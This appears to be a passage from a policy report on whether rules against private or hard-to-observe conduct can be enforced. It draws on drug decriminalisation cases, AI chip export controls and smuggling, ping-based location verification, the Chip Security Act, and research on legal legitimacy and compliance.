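MacCoun and colleagues used national surveys from 2001 to 2003 to study what adults thought would happen to someone caught with an ounce of marijuana for the first time. In the 2001 data, about 31% of people in states reputed to have decriminalised possession thought the maximum penalty was a possible prison sentence, compared with 33% in the other states. Nearly a third of both groups said they didn't know, and 6% of the whole sample believed that prison was mandatory, which was not true anywhere in the country.

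The "decriminalised" label was also partly wrong. Five of the 12 states that carried it still treated possession as a crime, while seven states without it did not. Sorting states by whether the law allowed a jail sentence still showed only small differences in belief. People who had used marijuana in the past year were somewhat better informed.

People had noticed the reforms when they were new. In states that decriminalised between April 1976 and July 1977, the share of final-year high school students who thought possession could lead to jail fell from 58% in 1976 to 18% in 1980. The samples were small, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Publicity seems to have informed people for a while, but a new generation then grew up without it.

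A penalty can't deter people who don't know about it, and reducing it won't encourage them either. This is a problem for any law that relies on private individuals to comply, including a ban on possessing certain AI models. Unlike a teenager who downloads an image generator, a cloud company employs lawyers to learn its duties.

### Marijuana stops in New York

In 1977, New York State decriminalised private possession of small amounts of marijuana, making it a violation for which police could not normally arrest anyone. Possession in public view remained a crime. On paper, this is close to what supporters of the effectiveness claim would recommend, since the law reserved its heavier penalty for conduct police could see.

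However, police could bring the conduct into view. In the 1990s New York City began pursuing minor offences to prevent serious ones, and officers stopped and searched large numbers of people on the street. By 2000, marijuana possession accounted for 15% of all adult arrests in the city. Critics said officers told people to empty their pockets and then arrested them for displaying marijuana in public. In 2011 the police commissioner ordered officers not to make arrests on that basis.

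In *Pot as Pretext*, Geller and Fagan analysed 2.2 million stops and arrests from 2004 to 2008 and found that marijuana enforcement fell disproportionately on Black neighbourhoods, even after accounting for local crime, poverty and the overall number of stops. Surveys showed that white teenagers used marijuana at least as much as Black teenagers, so rates of use gave no reason to expect this disparity. Geller and Fagan also found that a large share of the marijuana enforcement lacked a constitutional justification.

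The police justified this enforcement by arguing that people who commit small offences in public may also be carrying guns. Geller and Fagan found no significant relationship between marijuana enforcement and the chance of finding a weapon. Defenders replied that people expected to be searched, so few carried guns. That is possible, but crime also fell in many other large cities. When New York later cut recorded stops from about 686,000 in 2011 to fewer than 25,000 in 2015, serious crime did not rise.

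### What the stops did to young men's view of the police

Tyler, Fagan and Geller (2014), in *Street Stops and Police Legitimacy*, surveyed New York men aged 18 to 26. The more stops they had seen or experienced, the less legitimate they considered the police. The researchers measured legitimacy by whether the men trusted the police, felt obliged to obey them, and believed the police shared the public's values.

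The number of stops was linked to how legitimate the men considered the police, mainly through whether they thought officers had acted fairly and lawfully. Men who saw the police as less legitimate were also less inclined to obey the law or cooperate with officers.

They had some reason for doubt. Tyler and colleagues report that police made over 4.4 million stops between 2004 and 2012. About one in nine led to an arrest or a citation. Police found roughly 4,800 guns, in about 0.11% of stops. About one stop in five seems to have fallen short of the constitutional standard.

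The survey doesn't prove that stops caused the distrust. Men who already disliked the police may have behaved differently around them or remembered stops more readily. But the finding that fairness mattered more than the number of stops is plausible, and it suggests that possession laws can do harm that the legitimacy claim leaves out. These young men were reacting to how officers enforced rules, not to a lack of enforcement, and many had done nothing illegal.

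### Portugal

Since July 2001, possessing up to about ten days' supply of a drug for personal use has been an administrative offence in Portugal rather than a crime. Police still confiscate the drug and send the person to a local panel, which can suspend the case, impose a fine or encourage treatment. The government also expanded treatment, so any change after 2001 may have more than one cause.

Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens reported in 2010 that new HIV diagnoses among drug users fell from 907 in 2000 to 267 in 2008. Over a similar period, the number of people in treatment rose from about 24,000 to 39,000. But the share of adults who said they had ever used an illegal drug rose from 7.8% in 2001 to 12% in 2007. Part of that increase is probably because older people with little experience of drugs left the survey's age range as younger people entered it. The share who reported using drugs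 in the past year rose only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.7%.

Two years later Hughes and Stevens examined why one commentator had called the policy a resounding success and another a disaster. Each had picked the figures that suited him. One dispute was over drug deaths. More dead people had tested positive for drugs, but more had been tested, and doctors had attributed fewer deaths to drugs.

Portugal's experience is fairly good evidence that a country can remove criminal penalties for private possession without a surge in drug use. These evaluations did not measure respect for law, so they provide little evidence about whether the penalties had damaged it.

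### Oregon's reversal

In November 2020, 58% of Oregon's voters approved Measure 110. Starting in February 2021, it replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs with a $100 ticket. People could cancel the ticket by calling a hotline for a health screening, but those who ignored the ticket faced few consequences. In the first year, only about 1% of people who received tickets sought help through the hotline.

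Overdose deaths rose steeply, and researchers disagree about whether the measure was responsible:

| Researchers | Result |
|---|---|
| Noah Spencer, 2023 | 182 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of about 23% |
| Spruha Joshi and colleagues, 2023 | No association with fatal overdoses in the first year |
| Michael Zoorob and colleagues, 2024 | No association after accounting for the spread of fentanyl |

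Fentanyl reached the western states later than the eastern ones, and it was spreading through Oregon's drug supply just as the measure took effect. A comparison that ignores this will attribute some deaths caused by fentanyl to decriminalisation. Zoorob's result is therefore more convincing than Spencer's, although nobody can completely separate the two causes with only one state to study.

In March 2024, while researchers still disagreed, large majorities in both chambers of the legislature voted to make possession a crime again from September, with up to 180 days in jail, and to encourage counties to offer treatment instead. Much of the public's anger was about open drug use on the streets of Portland, and few voters could have seen what anyone was doing at home. A narrower law against public drug use might have answered many of the complaints, but Measure 110 had treated private and public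 possession alike.

### Why an AI model is not a drug

Methamphetamine gets used up, so users have to keep buying it and producers have to keep buying chemicals to make it. Even a short interruption in supply therefore affects existing users. Someone who has downloaded an AI model doesn't need to download it again, so closing a repository doesn't interrupt people who already have the model in the same way.

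Enforcement also can't raise the price of model weights the way it raised the price of drugs. Dobkin and Nicosia measured a tripling in price, which was possible because every gram costs money to make and smuggle. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and many people share them for free.

Rented computing is more like precursor chemicals, because customers need more of it for every large job. Owned chips are closer to laboratory equipment, which keeps working after the supplier closes.

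Addiction probably makes drug users harder to deter than most people who misuse AI. A student who wants a sexual picture of a classmate may give up if the first two websites refuse, whereas somebody in withdrawal will keep looking for drugs. Penalties have had modest effects on drug users, but they may deter AI misuse more effectively, at least where the chance of being caught is similar.

Drug deals also rarely produce a complaint, because the buyer and seller both want the deal. Police make up for this with informants, undercover purchases and street stops. But once the student in the earlier example posts the picture, the classmate can report it, and police don't have to search strangers to learn about it.

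## How well do export controls work once goods leave sight?

AI chip smuggling rarely has a victim who complains, so American officials have to find the chips themselves, often in countries where they have no power to search.

A customs officer can open a crate, count the chips and read the address on the label. But the legal restrictions depend mostly on who will use the chips and for what, which nobody at the port can see and which may change a year later. Rules that depend on the eventual user or purpose are called end-use controls.

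The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires an independent American laboratory to confirm a chip's speed before export, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Sellers must also identify any remote users in eight places, including Russia and Iran. A laboratory can confirm the speed in an afternoon, but the accuracy of the user list depends on what the buyer tells the seller.

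The law deals with this by basing an exporter's duties on what it knows. The November rule on remote access requires a licence only if the exporter has "knowledge" that a data centre will serve the restricted customers, as Morrison Foerster explain. Under export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller therefore can't safely ignore obvious warnings. But if routine checks find nothing, the seller keeps the sale, and investigating further may lose it a large customer.

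The November rule also uses a cruder test, based on destination, that officials can apply at the border. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore examine more sales, but honest buyers face extra paperwork.

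### Designs, files and conversations

Chip designs are harder to track than chips, which have to pass through a port. An engineer can email a design abroad in seconds or explain it to a foreign colleague in the same office. The explanation may count as a "deemed export" even though nothing has crossed a border. Commerce's June directive on Anthropic's hosted models was based on the same doctrine.

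Nobody knows how often illegal transfers of this kind happen. Prosecutions are rare and tend to depend on records or colleagues inside an institution. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, of sharing data from an Air Force drone project with graduate students from China and Iran. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the law covered the work.

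Companies can miss transfers on their own networks. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying files about the company's AI chips to a personal account in May 2022. He pasted the material into a notes program and saved it as PDFs, and Google did not discover the copying until late 2023. Prosecutors charged him with economic espionage and trade secret theft rather than export offences. An export investigator would have had the same trouble detecting the copying.

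Requiring a company to restrict access to sensitive files and record who opens them is workable because an inspector can check whether the company complies. A ban on what two engineers may say to each other over dinner, however, relies almost entirely on their willingness to obey it.

### How many chips reach China?

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. One of the best known comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS 2025). Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites a higher one covering two years. Both estimates come from statistical models, because investigators have direct evidence only of the schemes they have found.

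*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) counts documented cases using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports on a Financial Times investigation of the trade.

| Source | Period | Restricted chips reaching China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS estimate | 2024 | 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
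| Estimate cited by Tavenner | 2024–2025 | Over 450,000 |
| Financial Times, cited by Transformer | Three months of 2025 | $1 billion worth |
| University purchases found by Kondi | July 2025–January 2026 | At least 56, worth $1.7 million |
| Shipments found by Kondi | 2023–2025 | About $13.4 million worth |

The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the shipments in the trade data would contain about 440 more. That brings the total from the two searches to roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of the highest estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade, since many documents don't specify the chips inside a server.

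Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that the answer depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden. If investigators have found 20,000 chips, the total is 40,000 when half of all smuggling stays hidden and 200,000 when 90% does. No one can tell from the cases already found which total is closer.

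The real buyer of a chip may also be hidden. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that China's Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That would be several times the number of smuggled Nvidia chips in the table, though chip counts are a poor measure of computing power when the products differ. The scheme began to come to light in 2024, after a Canadian firm took apart a Huawei processor and found a chip made by TSMC.

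### Prosecutions and inspectors

In March 2026, prosecutors announced the largest American chip case, alleging that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers and passed many of them on to China. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) treats the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled, but the indictment alleged more specifically that at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. It also alleged that the conspirators set out thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to deceive inspectors.

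In an earlier case, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling offences. Prosecutors said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.

Smuggling can be profitable enough to outweigh a small risk of punishment. Suppose a smuggler buys $10 million of servers and sells them in China for $15 million. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, here $30 million. If the smuggler has no other costs, the fine removes the expected profit only if the chance of paying it exceeds one in six. Prison terms of up to 20 years strengthen the deterrent for people within reach of American courts, but a shell company in Malaysia can close to avoid penalties.

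The Bureau had fewer than 600 employees in 2024 to administer controls on everything from chips to chemicals. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* says that a single export-control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and that officials have historically checked under 1% of goods after export. Its author works for a compliance company, but one officer would struggle to visit the region's data centres regularly. For 2026, Congress set aside at least $10 million to enforce end-use rules on chips, according to Mayer Brown. That is 0.4% of the sales in the $2.5 billion case.

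Officials therefore depend on leads. Tavenner lists trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits abroad. Boston Global Forum's *Trump’s Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* cites a Reuters report that American authorities have hidden tracking devices in selected shipments. These devices can catch smuggling as it happens, but only if someone already suspects the shipment.

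A record of who owns the chips would be a cheaper source of leads. CNAS recommended that companies notify the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of controlled chips. Companies could still file false entries, but officials could check them against the next owner's records.

### What Nvidia said it knew

Nvidia designs most of these chips but often does not sell them to the final user. The chips may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

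The following month, Nvidia stopped selling chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to Kondi. Huang explained the decision to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months after arriving at a data centre, and that Nvidia's staff came to think Megaspeed did not want them to look in all the boxes.

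Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang acknowledged at the hearing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The Justice Department is investigating.

Huang blamed diversion on "our customers' customers' customer". That is plausible, but Nvidia could see enough to become suspicious of one very large buyer. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding Commerce Department letters that would show what the department had told Nvidia. The legal test is knowledge, so those letters could matter more than what Huang now says he believed.

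### Measuring distance with a ping

Location checks could let the seller or the Bureau follow chips after the sale. The most promising kind measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, or "ping":

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, to confirm which chip replied, and records the time taken.
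4. The server converts that time into the greatest possible distance.

The calculation is

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v the speed of the signal and t the round-trip time. Dividing by two accounts for the journey there and back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose an exporter is licensed to send a chip to Johor, in Malaysia, and the chip responds to a server in nearby Singapore in 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server, or 1,500 kilometres even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland.

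If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 3,000 kilometres, which includes the Chinese city of Shenzhen, but the chip might still be in Johor on a slow connection. A quick reply can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, but a slow one is weak evidence of where it is. Dorsey points out that a smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so tampering with the timing can only make a chip look farther away. To make it look closer, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine near the server answer in its place.

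### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that ping-based checks are feasible at a "non-trivial cost". CSET expects them to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks supporters have given too little attention to the checks' serious shortcomings.

The researchers compared methods by how accurate and secure they were and whether officials could repeat them and verify the results. Only pings and physical inspections met these criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results. It also recommends letting companies choose their method at first, making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and having a certified third party run the servers.

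Estimates of the cost of location verification differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the policy institute IAPS, estimated that a software system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, was $2.5–12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each annually. Even the highest figure is about the price of 400 chips, so cost alone is a weak objection to location verification.

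Chips that don't respond to pings are harder to deal with. A smuggler can keep a stolen chip offline so that it can't respond, but faulty chips and those in deliberately isolated data centres can't respond either. If the system covered a million chips and 1% stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 chips a month to ask about, in addition to any that smugglers had taken.

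A chip's location also does not show who is using it. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, describes reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could answer every ping correctly, so the Bureau would need the data centre's customer records to detect the remote use.

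### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, twice as long as the original bill allowed. Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted.

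Periodic inspections could satisfy the law as well as pings, but Rehman objects that the text doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The dummy servers in the $2.5 billion case make this a serious weakness, because a company with a month's warning has time to set up convincing fakes.

As of early December, the bill was not law. Negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip-security measures to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By mid-October, the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only a committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Rehman expected the final text in December.

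The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, and Nvidia has since built its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Huang told the Senate that the tool helps detect smuggling.

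The industry's stronger argument is that foreign buyers who suspect Washington can watch or disable their chips may choose Huawei's instead. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill says it does not require a kill switch, that pings do not read the data on a chip, and that companies would hold the location records unless they found evidence of diversion. These points largely answer the comparison with the Clipper chip, which was designed to give police access to private calls.

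It may not reassure a buyer worried about the next law. Foster plans to introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, which to a customer would be very close to a kill switch.

### Do leaky controls still work?

Export controls apparently stop Chinese companies from buying as many American chips as they want at the American price. The Financial Times found in 2025 that sellers in China charged about 50% more than the usual American price for servers with Nvidia's B200 chips, so a company with a fixed budget could buy only two-thirds as many. Enforcement can raise the price of chips, as it briefly did with methamphetamine.

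Chinese developers also appear to have too little computing power. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) says that legal sales of H200 chips help them make up for the shortage in the short term, which implies that smuggling had not met their needs. Moonshot's decision to stop taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 also suggests a shortage. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

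The DeepSeek delay is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips. China's own policies also restrict supply, so American controls don't explain the whole shortage. In January 2026, shortly after Washington allowed some H200 sales, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing the chips, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary.

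According to Tavenner, 450,000 smuggled chips would be enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. That many chips would matter a great deal to one developer but much less to a country's whole industry. The best Chinese open models were only a few months behind closed American ones on the British cyber tests described earlier. Controls may have slowed Chinese developers without keeping them from building very capable models, but nobody can observe how far ahead those developers would be with unrestricted access to chips.

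### How companies regard the rules

Nobody appears to have measured whether weak enforcement has changed companies' respect for export law. The public evidence is mostly remarks by people with a stake in the dispute. David Sacks, quoted by CAIS Action Fund, said companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". If so, weak enforcement may have given them an opportunity to profit without changing their opinion of the law.

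Nvidia has become more careful in public. It has created new compliance posts, and Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough until recently Nvidia's place in geopolitics". But he said this under oath during a criminal investigation, so fear of punishment explains the change at least as well as a new belief that the company should obey the rules.

Voluntary disclosures to the Bureau would also be an ambiguous measure. A rise could mean that companies take the rules more seriously, expect to be caught, or are breaking the rules more often. Anonymous surveys of compliance staff at server makers and distributors would be more informative, particularly if researchers ran them before and after the Chip Security Act took effect.

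## Do rules that cannot be enforced weaken respect for law?

The disputes over encryption, copyright, drugs and exports produced a lot of anger at the law. But researchers almost never measured people's respect for a law before and after those people learned that nobody could enforce it. The claim that unenforceable rules weaken respect for law therefore depends mostly on legal philosophy and on experiments about related questions.

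### Fuller and Tyler

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, such as keeping his rules secret or demanding the impossible. In the last failure, his officials act differently from the rules he has announced. Fuller called the requirement that official action match declared rules "congruence." He thought citizens owe obedience partly because a government commits itself to applying the rules it publishes.

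Fuller applied this idea to private acts that police can't see. At the time, many places still banned sex between consenting men at home. He opposed such bans without taking a position on sexual morality, arguing that police could not enforce them and that they invited blackmail and left a wide gap between the written law and practice. A ban on possessing an AI model could also invite blackmail, because a former partner may know what is on someone's computer.

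However, an officer who doesn't know about an offence isn't ignoring the law. If she would charge the student in the earlier example as soon as she learned of the images, her conduct matches the rule. The argument from congruence is stronger when officials have the evidence and don't act. Fuller was also describing what good law requires, so his account doesn't show how people react when a law falls short.

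For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and spoke to about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke laws, for example by littering, speeding or shoplifting. People who thought the authorities deserved obedience reported breaking the law less, and this belief predicted their behaviour better than their fear of being caught. Residents judged the authorities largely by whether officials listened to them, stayed neutral and treated them with respect. Researchers call this kind of treatment procedural justice.

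Tyler's finding suggests that a loss of respect for law would reduce compliance, since much of it comes from respect rather than enforcement. But it also suggests that many people will obey a rule when nobody is watching, which gives legislators a reason to keep some rules they can't enforce.

### Four reasons people might lose respect

The legitimacy claim combines several mechanisms, which make different predictions:

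| Mechanism | What people react to | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent weakness | Others break the rule and nothing happens | Respect falls when people learn how few violators are caught, even if they agree with the rule |
| Arbitrary enforcement | Police charge a handful of the many who break the rule | Charging one violator in a thousand does more damage than charging none |
| Intrusion | Police search or scan private devices to find violations | Respect falls as detection improves |
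| Moral disagreement | The law forbids something people think is harmless | Respect falls even if enforcement is perfect |

Of the four problems, only the law's apparent weakness concerns unobservability itself. The other three often accompany rules on private conduct, but a legislature can reduce them without making the conduct easier to observe. For instance, it can narrow an offence to acts that nearly everyone condemns, or prohibit mass scanning.

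Unenforceable rules also make the law look weak only to a limited extent, because an act that police can't see is usually hidden from the neighbours too. The student knows that they got away with making the images, but other people have to learn about such cases from friends, surveys, the news or sometimes the government itself. Nadler, in *Flouting the Law* (2005), cites the legal scholar Dan Kahan's point that a well-publicised crackdown on tax cheating can imply that everybody cheats. An illegal website that operates openly for years may therefore damage respect for law more than thousands of people breaking a rule at home.

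Most of the earlier cases fit mechanisms other than apparent weakness. The Clipper chip, the order to Apple and message scanning provoked anger about intrusion. The American lawsuits against a small fraction of file sharers looked arbitrary, while young Swedes' views of file sharing suggest moral disagreement with the law. New York's street stops were both arbitrary and intrusive, and Prohibition probably combined moral disagreement with apparent weakness. The closest example of apparent weakness alone is David Sacks's remark about companies knowingly ignoring chip smuggling.

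### Does one bad law affect obedience to others?

Judges and scholars had long claimed that an unjust law breeds contempt for law in general. Nadler found no experiments testing this claim, so she ran three.

In the first, 98 students read newspaper stories about laws on property seizure, income tax and landlords' searches of tenants' homes. One group's stories made the laws sound reasonable and the other's made them sound unjust. A different experimenter then asked the students, in what seemed to be a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight minor offences. Those who had read about unjust laws rated themselves more likely to offend overall, by 0.41 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Illegal software copying was the only offence that showed a clear difference by itself. With about 49 students in each group, an effect of that size would reach statistical significance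 in only about half of repeat experiments.

In the other two experiments, people read about a teenager who did nothing while his friend murdered a child. In one version the teenager went to prison for a year, and in the other he went unpunished. They then acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping cart and faced life in prison under a "three strikes" law. Nadler counted a not-guilty verdict as disobedience, because the judge had told jurors to apply the law whatever their sympathies.

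| Participants | Not guilty, after reading that the teenager went unpunished | Not guilty, after reading that he went to prison |
|---|---|---|
| 228 students | 43% | 41% |
| 149 adults online, including a group that read neither version | 39% | 16% |

The students showed no overall effect. The adults showed a large one, but 24% of those who had read nothing about the teenager also chose not guilty. Neither of the other groups differed significantly from them, so reading about an unjust result may have reduced obedience, reading about a just one may have increased it, or both. The verdict is also an odd measure of disrespect for law, since many people would see acquitting a homeless man to spare him a life sentence as mercy.

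Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, measured actual misbehaviour. Students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion, and the researchers secretly recorded who kept a borrowed pen. After a conviction, 25% of students with strong pro-choice convictions took the pen, compared with 4% of the others. After an acquittal, none of the strongly pro-choice students did, compared with 15% of the others. Whether the doctor's trial was fair made no significant difference, which counts somewhat against the view that fair procedure can make up for a verdict people consider immoral. However, only 40 students read about a conviction, so the result depends on a few pens.

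In a second study, 106 adults flipped a coin at home and reported the result online. Tails let them earn up to $2 extra, and nobody could check. Of the people who had just written about someone else's immoral act, 76% reported tails, compared with 60.5% of those who had written about an ordinary Tuesday. Mullen and Nadler tested each group against the 50% expected by chance, and only the first differed significantly. The difference between the two groups could easily be luck, because they had only about 25 and 43 people.

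If half the coins in the ordinary-Tuesday group landed on heads, about four-fifths of the people who got heads admitted it, even though they could have lied undetected and made slightly more money. Most of them therefore followed a rule that nobody could enforce.

These experiments mainly test the effect of moral disagreement. The story of the unpunished teenager comes closer to testing the effect of a law that appears weak, but everyone knew what he had done, so the law did not fail for lack of detection.

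### When people see others break a rule

Field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen come closer to testing apparent weakness. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, arranged for passers-by to see or hear that somebody had broken one rule, and then watched whether they broke another:

| Sign that others had broken a rule | Rule the researchers tested | Violations without the sign | Violations with it |
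|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a notice banning it | Don't litter | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a police notice | Don't go through the gap in the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping carts left in a car park | Don't litter | 30% | 58% |
| The sound of illegal fireworks | Don't litter | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Don't steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a mailbox | Don't steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

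The littering effects are large, but the theft results depend on fewer people. Nine of 71 passers-by stole at the clean mailbox, and 16 of 60 stole at the one with graffiti.

Keizer and colleagues doubt that people misbehaved because they thought the police were lax. Groningen's police generally tolerate littering but not theft, so a passer-by should infer little from litter about the risk of being caught stealing. The researchers think that seeing a broken rule makes people care less about behaving properly and more about convenience or money. That is plausible, although a passer-by might also take a dirty street as a sign that nobody watches it.

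In a follow-up that bears even more directly on the legitimacy claim, University of Groningen (2010) reports that an anti-litter sign in an already littered place led to more litter and encouraged other violations. Pacific Standard's *‘Do Not Litter’ Signs Can Be Counterproductive* quotes the researchers' advice: "Do not place prohibition signs where the rules are not enforced." Good conduct could also spread. Nearly twice as many people helped a stranger who had dropped some shopping if they had just seen a pavement cleaner at work.

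*Broken windows revisited* (2017), by the sociologist Beate Volker, suggests that signs of disorder do affect behaviour, but less than the original studies had suggested. It covers 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods, and the effect varied with the neighbourhood and the person. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, found in laboratory experiments that bad behaviour spread more readily between rules that seemed similar. If that holds outside the laboratory, people who see others ignore a ban on certain AI models may become more careless about other software rules without becoming more likely to steal.

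The Groningen experiments all involved violations that people could detect. Anyone could see the graffiti and the bicycles, and passers-by read the sign while looking at the litter. Someone who hears about a ban on making certain images at home doesn't see anyone breaking it. The results are therefore a better argument for acting against open violations, such as advertisements for "nudify" sites, than for repealing a ban on private creation. The experiments also measured behaviour rather than beliefs about the law, so they can't show that respect for law fell.

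### Does greater legitimacy increase obedience?

People might keep obeying the law even if an unenforceable rule made it seem less legitimate. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance* (Walters and Bolger, 2019) combined 64 studies with over 112,000 participants to examine how closely belief in the law's legitimacy is related to compliance.

| Relationship | Correlation, all studies | Correlation, studies that followed people over time |
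|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Fair treatment and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.14 means that differences in legitimacy beliefs account for about 2% of the differences in compliance, and a correlation of 0.23 about 5%. Small effects can matter across a population, and the stronger result in studies that followed people over time gives Tyler's theory some support. But that result comes from only seven samples, and it falls to 0.19 after correcting for possible unpublished studies.

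Correlations also can't show that legitimacy causes obedience. A person brought up to trust authority may both think well of the police and obey the law, even if neither affects the other. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that nobody had established the causal link. Their 2020 review of newer studies, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reached much the same conclusion. They argue that a lifetime of family, community and historical influences shapes people's views of the law, so one encounter with an officer is unlikely to change those views. One unenforced statute about AI seems even less likely to do so.

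A randomised trial gives mixed support to the theory. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) assigned 28 officers and 120 high-crime places in three American cities either to intensive training in fair treatment or to ordinary policing. Crime fell by 14% in the places with trained officers relative to the others, and residents there were less likely to think the police harassed people. But residents did not see the police as significantly more legitimate, so increased legitimacy is a doubtful explanation for the fall in crime.

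Other experiments are more favourable to Tyler. In a doctoral thesis that draws on a Scottish police trial and several online experiments, Posch finds causal evidence that procedural justice is central to how contact with the police affects people's views of them. The dispute is partly about how far such results, which rest on questionnaire answers, apply to people's actual behaviour.

### Rules that work without enforcement

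Some legal scholars predict nearly the opposite of the legitimacy claim. Under their expressive theory of law, a law can change behaviour by stating what a society disapproves of, even if officials rarely enforce it. Cass Sunstein's example is a rule that owners must clean up after their dogs, which may strengthen the habit although the police almost never fine anyone. Richard McAdams emphasises the information a law conveys. Smokers learn from a ban on smoking in certain places that other people now object, so they may stop smoking there to avoid disapproval.

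People seem to take moral cues from the law. PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* describes four experiments in which participants judged the same act to be more wrong when it was illegal. This held even when the person in the story had broken the law unintentionally. Participants were judging other people, however, and might be more forgiving of themselves.

McAdams's mechanism is weaker inside the home, where no bystander can object. But a student who makes sexual images of a classmate may want to show them to friends, and a friend who knows that making them is a crime has an extra reason to object. A creation offence could also help the student's parents or university explain why the conduct is serious.

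Bans on smacking children are the best example of a law that is hard to enforce, because smacking mostly happens at home and police seldom hear of it. Sweden banned it in 1979 without adding a new criminal penalty, and the public did not lose respect for the law for lack of prosecutions. The government sent a brochure to families with children and printed information on milk cartons, and within about two years more than 90% of Swedes knew of the law. The share of Swedes who thought physical punishment necessary fell from 53% in 1965 to 11% in 1994.

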